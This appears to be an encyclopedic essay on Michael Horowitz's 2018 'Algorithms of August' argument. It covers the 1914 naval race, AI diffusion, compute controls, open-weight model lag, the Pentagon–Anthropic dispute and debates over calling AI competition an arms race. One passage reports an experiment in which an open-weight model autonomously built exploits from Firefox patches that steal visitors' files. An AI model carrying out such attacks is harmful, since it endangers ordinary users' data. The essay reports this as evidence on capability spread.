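# Michael Horowitz's "The Algorithms of August" and the 1914 analogy for AI arms races

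## The essay, its title and the events of 1914

*The Algorithms of August* is a short essay on military competition over artificial intelligence (AI) by the American political scientist Michael C. Horowitz. Foreign Policy magazine published it online on 12 September 2018 and in print on pages 30 to 32 of its Fall 2018 special issue on the future of war. Horowitz argues that an AI arms race is coming but will look unlike the earlier races over battleships and nuclear weapons. An arms race here means that rivals build up military power competitively, each in response to the other. The title plays on *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's 1962 history of the opening of the First World War, and will remind readers who know that book of 1914.

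Horowitz studies how military technology spreads. He has taught at the University of Pennsylvania since 2007, and his first book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is about the money and reorganisation that armed forces need to adopt a new way of fighting. According to his curriculum vitae (Horowitz, 2024), he worked at the Department of Defense from April 2022 to August 2024, as director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and as a deputy assistant secretary, and then returned to the university. The essay predates his work in that office. The university magazine Omnia describes the office's job as shaping American defence policy on new technologies, including AI.

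Jonathan Tepperman (2018), the magazine's editor in chief, introduced the issue with a letter about the crossbow, which the Church declared hateful to God in 1139, with little effect. He argued that new weapons are hard to restrain and used Horowitz's essay to explain why AI would be even harder. Tepperman wrote that private actors are even harder to hold to rules than governments, and that corporations with their own agendas largely develop both AI and the tools of cybersecurity. On this point he cited Horowitz and the journalist Neri Zilber, who wrote about mercenary hackers. Elsewhere in the issue, Tarah Wheeler described the neglected infrastructure that leaves countries open to cyberattack, and Kate Higgins-Bloom of the US Coast Guard predicted that the next great-power war would be over fish.

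### The argument

AI and world power were already a common topic by 2018. Horowitz had collected some examples that May at the start of a longer article for the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Vladimir Putin had said that the leader in AI would rule the world. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted a national AI strategy like the one the United States had for space during the Cold War, and Elon Musk feared that unchecked AI could set off a third world war.

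In the Foreign Policy essay, Horowitz accepts the premise that a race is coming but rejects the usual picture of it as a face-off between the United States and China. His reason is that AI is software, whereas battleships and nuclear weapons are hardware. He draws this contrast in one short sentence, without the details given here. A battleship needed a shipyard, armour plate, heavy guns and usually two or three years of work, and a foreign naval attaché could count the hulls on the slipways. A program costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run it. The need for powerful computers matters more now than it did in 2018.

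He then classes AI as a general-purpose technology. Economists usually apply this term to a technology that spreads into most industries, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Horowitz's examples are electricity and the combustion engine, which are not weapons but which every modern army depends on. He had made the same comparison in the May article, where he called such technologies "enabling".

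Horowitz concludes that the competition will be broad, because so many people have a reason to develop the technology, and that the line between civilian and military uses will be blurry. The same engine can power a delivery van or an army lorry, and software that finds cars in aerial photographs for a mapping company needs little more work to find tanks.

Horowitz therefore forecasts many AI arms races rather than a single, exclusively military one. He expects countries, and sometimes violent non-state groups, to write their own algorithms or adapt those of private companies for their particular tasks. Some of these efforts might not be arms races in the strict sense, since a government that buys software to schedule aircraft repairs may not be responding to a rival.

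To support his claim about private companies, Horowitz cites a McKinsey Global Institute report that put private investment in AI in North America at $15 billion to $23 billion in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes that year. The largest share came from companies such as Google and Microsoft. During the Cold War, by contrast, government spending came first and led to private innovation, as well as to GPS and the internet. The ratio is rough because it leaves out classified programmes and compares a whole continent's private investment with one government's budget. But the gap is large enough that the point about who was paying for the research does not depend on the exact figure.

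Horowitz grants that the United States and China lead in AI. China said that it held more than 20 percent of patents in the field, and it planned to build an AI sector worth $150 billion by 2030. A self-reported count and a target are weak evidence of how good Chinese systems were. Yet he thinks that other countries with advanced technology sectors, such as Canada, France and Singapore, could also make major advances or build on others' lower-level ones. This is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developers to other states, firms and groups.

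As AI spreads, more countries acquire a stake in rules for it, since more of them will have the technology or face someone who does, but more governments also acquire a reason to go it alone. Horowitz makes both points in one sentence. Together they make rules harder to agree on, because an agreement among many capable states needs more signatures and each possible signatory has more to gain by staying out.

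The printed subtitle of Horowitz's essay is bolder, warning that both the United States and China "could be left in the dust". Two of his earlier works help explain how the leading countries could fall behind. In the May article, he considered whether private development would make military AI spread fast. If it did, first-mover advantage, the benefit of adopting a technology before one's rivals, would shrink, and other countries could use the results of early research as well as the country that had paid for it. In his 2010 book, he argued that armed forces have to reorganise to benefit from a new technology, and that large, successful ones often find this hard. A smaller power could therefore get more out of the same software.

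In the same article, however, Horowitz allowed for the opposite outcome. If military uses of AI proved difficult to derive from commercial products, the first movers, most likely the United States and China, would keep their lead. The subtitle warns about only one of these two outcomes. Judging whether software spread as he expected requires evidence from since 2018.

### The title

Tuchman was an American who wrote history for general readers, and *The Guns of August* won her a Pulitzer Prize in 1963. She begins with the funeral of King Edward VII in May 1910, goes through the war plans of the great powers, and follows the armies from the outbreak of war to the eve of the Battle of the Marne in early September 1914. Most of the book is about the fighting, with much less on the diplomacy of July 1914.

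The reputation of Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* owes a lot to President John F. Kennedy, who read it in the year of the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert later recalled him saying that he did not want anyone to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. Since then people have used Tuchman's title as shorthand for inadvertent war, a war that no side set out to start.

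Hardly any of this appears in Horowitz's argument. The paragraphs that lay out his thesis mention neither Tuchman nor the crisis of 1914. He mentions battleships once, alongside nuclear weapons, as an example of what AI is unlike. He is therefore contrasting AI with the naval race before 1914, not with the outbreak of war.

The essay's subject is different from the one its title might suggest, which is the danger that fast machines will hurry governments into a war, much as army timetables are supposed to have done in 1914. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a warning of this kind in the same issue. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he compares autonomous weapons to the trading programs that have caused sudden stock market crashes. Regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but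 there is no equivalent on the battlefield, and Scharre fears a "flash war".

Horowitz may not have chosen the title, since magazine editors often write headlines. The web address he gives for the essay in his curriculum vitae contains a different headline, a question about whether the United States will lose the AI arms race. That wording implies a single race with one winner, an idea he argues against. The subtitle is closer to what he wrote than either the title or this other headline.

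### The naval race, 1898–1912

The battleships in Horowitz's contrast belong to a rivalry between Britain and Germany that began in the 1890s. Britain had the world's largest navy and, since 1889, a policy of keeping it at least as strong as the next two combined. Germany had a formidable army but a modest fleet. Kaiser Wilhelm II and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took charge of the naval office in 1897, set out to expand the fleet with navy laws in 1898 and 1900, the second of which set a target of 38 battleships. Tirpitz wanted a fleet so strong that Britain, even if it won, would lose too many ships to remain safe against other navies, and would therefore treat Germany with more respect. He did not think this required matching the Royal Navy ship for ship. Britain responded by building more ships, and it settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

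In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*. She carried ten 12-inch guns, where most earlier battleships had four heavy guns, and her steam turbines made her faster than any of them. The prewar arms race was already some eight years old, although *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) repeats the common claim that dreadnoughts sparked it. The new ship outclassed every battleship afloat, including Britain's own, so Britain's large lead in older ships suddenly counted for less and Germany could compete in the new type on more equal terms. Germany began its own dreadnoughts in 1907 and in 1908 raised its building rate to four large ships a year. In 1909, amid a public scare that the Germans were secretly building even faster, Britain ordered eight in a single year's programme.

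Germany could not keep this up. From 1912 its building rate fell to about two large ships a year, and its government shifted its attention to the army, which faced both France and a recovering Russia. Talks in Berlin in February 1912 produced no naval agreement and both countries kept building, but the race had slowed and Britain was clearly ahead. When war began, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns but thinner armour) in service, and Germany had 17.

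### From Sarajevo to 4 August 1914

The battleship race had thus passed its height two years before the war, and the pace of the final crisis depended on armies rather than fleets. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia. Germany promised its ally support in early July, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum. Serbia accepted most of the demands but not all. On 25 July Serbia began to mobilise (call up, equip and move its army for war), and Austria-Hungary ordered a partial mobilisation against it the same day. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, began preparatory measures on 26 July, and the rest of the crisis took eight days.

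| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Austro-Hungarian guns shell Belgrade. Tsar Nicholas II approves general mobilisation, then cuts it back in the evening to a partial one against Austria-Hungary. |
| 30 July | The tsar reverses himself and orders general mobilisation, to start the next day. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation. Germany proclaims a state of imminent danger of war and gives Russia twelve hours to stop. |
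| 1 August | France and then Germany order general mobilisation. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg. Germany demands free passage through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Belgium refuses. Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

Although the quarrel began in the Balkans, Germany made its demand on Belgium because of its war plan. The general staff expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to march through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army over long distances and with fewer railways. Every day of Russian mobilisation therefore left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of the order to mobilise, so for Germany mobilising came very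 close to starting the war, whereas the Russian army could have mobilised and waited behind its own border. An attack on Belgium also gave Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in an 1839 treaty, its public reason to fight. Historians still disagree about whether timetables like these drew governments into a war they did not want, or whether some governments, above all Germany and Austria-Hungary, knowingly took the risk.

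## Software, private firms and many competitors

Horowitz's contrast between AI and the battleship depends on his claim that no state keeps a monopoly on AI for long, because civilian firms develop it to sell and other firms and governments copy or adapt their work. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he explained in detail how AI could spread quickly or slowly.

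### Fast and slow diffusion

On the fast path, AI spreads as railways did. In the nineteenth century, merchants wanted railways to move goods as much as generals wanted them to move troops, and commercial demand produced dense networks in so many countries that no army could keep an advantage in them. AI firms also have reason to sell widely and to copy each other. Some give their tools away, as Google did in 2015 with TensorFlow, its software for building AI systems. Horowitz thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow closely. Advanced armed forces would then have systems of similar quality, so he expected them to compete on quantity, for instance with swarms of cheap drones, and on how well they used their systems.

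On the slow path, armed forces cannot simply adapt commercial products. Some of the most valuable military software, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian counterpart. Image recognition has civilian versions, but a battlefield version has to withstand jamming, hacking and attempts to fool it. Rivals would have to steal such systems, as the Soviet Union stole atomic bomb secrets, or work out from the outside how they operate.

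Horowitz also saw the cost of computing power as an obstacle to the spread of AI. If only the richest companies and countries could afford to train new algorithms, everyone else would get AI mainly through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and the leaders would stay ahead. This can happen even when the military and civilian products are nearly the same, which is roughly the situation in 2026.

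### Adoption capacity and the aircraft carrier

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book, holds that who adopts a new way of fighting, and who gains from it, depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit of hardware and whether the underlying technology is sold commercially. The organisational change depends on how far an armed force must rethink its main task and lower the standing of the people who now run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour states that are already rich and strong, while cheap ones that upset those habits give weaker or younger organisations a chance to overtake them.

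The aircraft carrier is expensive and requires a navy to change how it fights. Britain's navy invented it in 1918, but its leaders had made their careers in battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the big guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield, able to strike on its own. Few countries could follow them, because learning to launch and recover aircraft in coordination with the rest of a fleet takes far longer than building the ship. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China's navy, after twenty years of work, was only starting to become competent.

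The British case is more complicated than the theory suggests. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period and had other priorities, so the admirals' preference for battleships only partly explains why Britain fell behind. British carrier aircraft also put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto in November 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor. Still, Britain, which invented the carrier, had lost its lead in carrier warfare by then, and lack of access to the technology was not the reason.

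For AI, the theory implies that some uses will spread much faster than others. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to label objects in drone footage automatically, threatened nobody's career, but a drone that could replace a piloted jet threatened the careers of pilots. The US Navy had tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself, but chose not to develop it into an armed aircraft. Instead, it bought the MQ-25, a drone that refuels piloted jets. Horowitz thought that people might later see this decision as an early sign of American decline.

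### The money

The figures in Horowitz's essay now look small. Against the $15 billion to $23 billion that private investors put into AI across North America in 2016, Stanford University's AI Index counted $109 billion in the United States alone in 2024. By August 2026 a single company, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

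Military spending has grown as well. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget, which would be about $9 billion in a budget of $900 billion. Stanford's figure is about twelve times as large, close to the ratio Horowitz reported. The years and definitions differ, so the match is partly luck, but private spending is clearly still much larger.

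China appears to have met its $150 billion goal early. A 2017 government plan called for a core AI industry worth that much (1 trillion yuan) by 2030, and in January 2026 the industry ministry said it expected the 2025 total to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan. The ministry also decides which companies count as core AI, so its figure is better evidence of official enthusiasm than of technical strength.

### Software that needs chips

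The claim that AI is software rather than hardware has held up less well. Horowitz had already qualified it in the May article, writing that AI is software that takes a lot of hardware to create.

That hardware is unusually easy to withhold from a rival. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can build. The US government took advantage of this in October 2022, when it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Donald Trump loosened them, announcing that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Horowitz and two colleagues published a commentary on the decision for the Council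 on Foreign Relations, a think tank where he is a senior fellow.

As a result, computing power is distributed very unevenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, including Canada, France and Singapore. Outsiders can therefore measure part of the AI competition, though less exactly than a naval attaché could count warships.

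Anthropic has published contrary evidence. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 chips three months. At around $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 billion, which many governments but few companies could pay.

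In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the web forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that would slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to attract attention might soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

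A training run is also only the last step in a long search. Researchers have to test many ideas that fail, and the tests need chips too. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

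Here L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. If China had as much research labour as the United States but one-seventh of the computing power, roughly the ratio in Epoch's figures, its software would improve at about 40 percent of the American rate. This is only an illustration, because the formula describes work inside a company and the national totals include chips that only serve customers. Some algorithmic gains also favour whoever has the most chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, saves a larger share of computing power in big training runs than in small ones.

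Horowitz's contrast therefore applies much better to a finished model than to the work of making the next one. But the formula leaves out copying, which is central to his argument.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to measure how long a leader's advantage lasts. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from each major open-weight model's release to the first day a public closed model had matched or beaten its score on an index of standard tests.

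| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them, was 93 days behind. The gap has fluctuated since 2024 without closing or growing steadily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of about four months, based partly on the length of tasks that models can complete.

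These estimates probably understate the leaders' advantage because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score in private well before they release anything. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

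Test scores may also overstate the followers' abilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs, though 11 tasks are too few to be conclusive. Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed, and consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

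The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where the military use is obvious. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found GLM-5.3 about level with the best closed models of that spring. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests.

GLM-5.3 was still dangerous despite being half a year behind. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In an offline experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 did this without human help for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same approach failed against Chrome. The Firefox result strongly supports Horowitz's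 warning that non-state groups would adapt others' algorithms, since almost any group can afford $1,000.

AI also spreads from China to the United States. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the Republican chairs of two House committees found American companies large and small adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their concern suggests that the United States does not have a monopoly on useful AI.

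However, the field of developers is narrower than Horowitz expected. Every model in Raschka's comparison comes from an American or a Chinese company. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company leads the field, and other countries mostly use models rather than develop them. Even running the largest models requires substantial hardware. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would nearly fill the memory of eight H200 chips.

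Whether a lead of three to seven months matters depends on how quickly the leader can use it. Armed forces usually take years to put new equipment into service, so a rival could often catch up before the leader had gained much. A lead of a few months might be enough for a cyberattack, which doesn't require that preparation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Horowitz's essay also implies that governments will depend on companies they do not control. The clearest test of this so far is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and, in early 2026, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials had previously reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with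 the Pentagon within a day.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

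The dispute supports Horowitz on where the technology comes from. The Pentagon wanted a commercial product and had no equivalent of its own. Tepperman's worry that private actors are harder to restrain than governments fits this case less well, since the company asked for limits and the government rejected them. Anthropic also had little power to insist on those limits. It could withhold its product, but the Pentagon could punish it and turn to a competitor. The outcome might have been different if there had been only one capable supplier.

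The appeals court's reasoning also shows a limit to treating AI as software that anyone can copy. A customer of a closed model usually gets access to a service that the company running it can change, whereas a navy owned a battleship once it was delivered. An open-weight model avoids this problem, which helps explain why the House chairs want better American ones.

### From invention to adoption

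Horowitz's recent work emphasizes the use of AI even more. In *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, an April 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, he and Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, argued that the United States could build the best models and still lose if its government and armed forces were slow to use them. Their argument puts the United States in the Royal Navy's position in the aircraft carrier example.

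Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, went further that September in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, also in Foreign Affairs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They argued that American leaders were too preoccupied with building it, while China was using existing AI across its economy and armed forces.

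"Delusion" looks too strong after the progress of 2026. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's combined capabilities index, exceeding what the earlier trend predicted. But organisations can still be slow to adopt AI while models improve, and faster improvement leaves the slow ones further behind.

A harder objection is that being first might bring a lasting advantage. In the May article, Horowitz wrote that AGI would create a real finishing line only if the first country to build it could lock in its lead, and he judged that unlikely because others would catch up too soon. The lag in open-weight models since 2024 is consistent with his view, but people did most of the research in that period. Kaplan now writes of the need to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. If that process let a company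 turn a three-month lead into one of several years, its rivals would have much weaker systems to adopt, however good they were at adopting AI.

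## Whether AI competition is an arms race

Horowitz kept the phrase "arms race" but made it plural. Whether the phrase fits AI depends on how one defines an arms race.

The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a strict definition of an arms race in 1979, and Scharre applied it to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under this definition, countries are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time, and when competition between them, rather than domestic politics, drives the growth. They must also be roughly comparable in strength, and each country's foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on the others'. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25.

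Wallace studied 99 serious disputes to find out whether arms races lead to war. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted each world war several times, once for each pair of countries that fought. One of them, Paul Diehl, recounted in 1983 and found a much weaker link. Calling a competition an arms race is therefore a poor way to predict a war.

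### The battleships

The Anglo-German naval race, which Scharre gives as a classic example of an arms race, does not fit Wallace's definition neatly. From 1900 to 1910, German naval spending rose from about £7 million to £21 million a year, or roughly 11 percent annually before adjusting for inflation. British spending rose from about £29 million to £40 million, or about 3 percent annually. Both grew by more than 10 percent a year at the same time only between 1908 and 1910, around the time of the scare over secret German shipbuilding.

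Rivalry was clearly one cause of the naval buildup before 1914. Besides ordering extra ships in 1909, Britain brought battleships home from the Mediterranean to face the German fleet. But German domestic politics also contributed. Tirpitz's navy laws fixed the size of the fleet years in advance, partly to stop parliament from cutting it, and steelmakers and a large Navy League campaigned for more ships. The two sides were also unequal, with Britain still spending about twice as much on its navy as Germany in 1910. If the dreadnought competition only just qualifies as an arms race, it would be unfair to exclude AI competition for narrowly missing one condition.

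### The military budget for AI

Military spending on AI is far too low to meet this condition for an arms race. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably have comparable strength and closely connected defence policies. But he cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

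Wallace measured the growth rate of military spending, not how it was divided, but AI's share of the budget limits how much it can affect the total. To add five percentage points to the growth of a $700 billion budget, AI spending would have had to rise from $5 billion to $40 billion in a year. The Royal Navy, by contrast, took about 60 percent of British defence spending in 1910, so a naval race could substantially increase total spending.

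The analytics firm Govini found that Pentagon spending on AI, big data and cloud computing rose from $5.6 billion in 2011 to $7.4 billion in 2016, growth of less than 6 percent a year. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. All these figures are rough because, as Scharre notes, nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles.

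The budgets have grown since then, but the American proportion was still small in 2026. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for that year, about 1.3 percent of a total of roughly $1 trillion, and most of it was for drones rather than the software that runs them. China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2022. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold, although the official figure leaves out some military spending.

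In January 2026 Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50 percent more than the year before. That increase would far exceed Wallace's threshold, but it would be an AI arms race only if a large part of the money went to AI and China raised its own spending in response. Scharre's conclusion that AI competition is not an arms race still holds on the 2026 figures.

Scharre prefers a broader term, the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Steps that make one state safer often make others less safe. If the others respond, everyone may end up worse off, even without a surge in spending. In Scharre's example from the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, which led to more suffering on both sides without much military advantage for either. The term fits AI better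 than "arms race" does, but it covers so many rivalries that applying it to AI does little to show how dangerous this one is.

### A competition over adoption

In an October 2025 podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the rivalry between the American and Chinese armed forces as an "adoption competition". He said that defence leaders call AI their top priority while their budgets favour the Joint Strike Fighter, a piloted jet. Leading American laboratories might be six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, he said, but he considered that lead meaningless because he thought the American armed forces were at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the best available AI.

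This is close to Horowitz's own recent view, but it depends on the armed forces staying slow, and they may not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes an "AI acceleration strategy" that the Pentagon announced in January 2026. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, an enthusiast for the strategy, wants the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of their public release.

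Niall Ferguson quotes press reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven system with Claude in the 2026 war against Iran, in which the Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. He thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate the importance of AI. But Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023, so at least some military users were less than five years behind AI developers. If the delay before military use ever shrank to a month, a three-month lead would matter again.

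In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation also count adoption among at least five races between the United States and China. These include races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. Horowitz had many competitors in mind rather than two. Kahl and Mitre's version better describes who builds the leading models in 2026, but Horowitz's takes more account of countries such as Ukraine that adapt AI for their own wars.

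### Objections to the language of racing

Two months after Horowitz's essay, Foreign Affairs published *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding of Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*. Lee, an investor, predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States. The review argued that people who talk of a race tend to overrate the rival. Lee had called China the "Saudi Arabia of data", but data, unlike oil, is mostly useful for questions about the thing it records, so Chinese shopping records are of little use for a missile. Other analysts had pointed to China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, but it had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

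Zwetsloot and colleagues' caution about China has held up only in part. Chinese models have come close to the best American ones but have not overtaken them. They also warned that a Cold War mindset could lead governments to spread dangerous capabilities by accident or to deploy unsafe weapons, and those risks do not depend on which country is ahead.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge went further in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), arguing that arms race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it turns other countries into enemies and makes it harder to work with them on safety. A real race would give competitors a reason to cut corners, and a winner might gain too much power. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cited their paper in noting that talk of an arms race was growing, against experts' recommendations.

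The British naval scare of 1909 is an example of what worried them. Ministers warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. Germany had nine by then, but Britain had already paid for its extra ships.

The race with China has become an argument against regulation in American AI policy. Niall Ferguson recounts that in May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June. The race rhetoric gave him a respectable public reason for the delay, but it may not have changed the outcome, since the companies had their own reasons to dislike the order.

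An article on the legal site Lawfare objects that competition over AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. That is a fair point against the word "race", but it doesn't distinguish AI from earlier arms races. The naval race had no finish line either, and it slowed when Germany decided to spend more on its army.

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, raises a more basic problem. People can race even when the situation does not reward racing, just as chess champions could play fiercely at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. She compares AI companies and governments to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether treasure or enemy soldiers are inside. Her argument comes down to a comparison of costs and benefits. Even for someone who cares about nobody else, rushing pays only if

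g × V > r × D

Here g is how much rushing raises the chance of winning, V is the value of winning rather than losing, r is how much rushing raises the chance of a disaster, and D is the harm the disaster would do to whoever rushed. If rushing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 5 to the chance of disaster, it is a mistake when D is more than four times V. Battleships were expensive, but there was no risk that they would act against the navy that built them.

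However, r may be small when many others are rushing too, because a single builder who slows down may hardly reduce the danger. Rushing can then look sensible again. Slowing down together would reduce the danger much more, which is why Grace objects when people cite the race as a reason not to try to do so.

### The case for a real race

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) says that the competition is real and that the United States is losing it. Ferguson is a technology investor and documentary film-maker who discloses stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, so he has a financial interest in the build-up. He thinks AI and drones are changing what makes a country powerful, and that a future superpower will have to invest as heavily as the United States and the Soviet Union did in nuclear weapons.

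Most of his evidence comes from Ukraine, which he says makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. Manufacturers work directly with combat units and release new versions within weeks, and drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. He argues that people cannot coordinate so many weapons or react quickly enough to stop them, so armies will need AI for both. This had not happened by late 2025, when Scharre told Rodriguez that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely and that the drones did not really work together.

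Russia and Ukraine are responding to each other's weapons, but they are at war, and an arms race normally means a build-up in peacetime. Charles Ferguson's figures suggest that the United States is not in an arms race. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise production to 300,000 military drones by 2027, about one-twentieth of what he says Ukraine makes. He expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 million to 15 million drones in 2026, though many of those are for civilian buyers. He is mainly urging the United States to start racing.

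He also disagrees with Horowitz about who will benefit. He believes AI in large data centres will control enormous drone forces, which favours major powers over small ones, although he expects many middling powers to acquire useful weapons. He doubts arms control can prevent this, because governments can hide software and training data, and inspections would give rivals a chance to spy.

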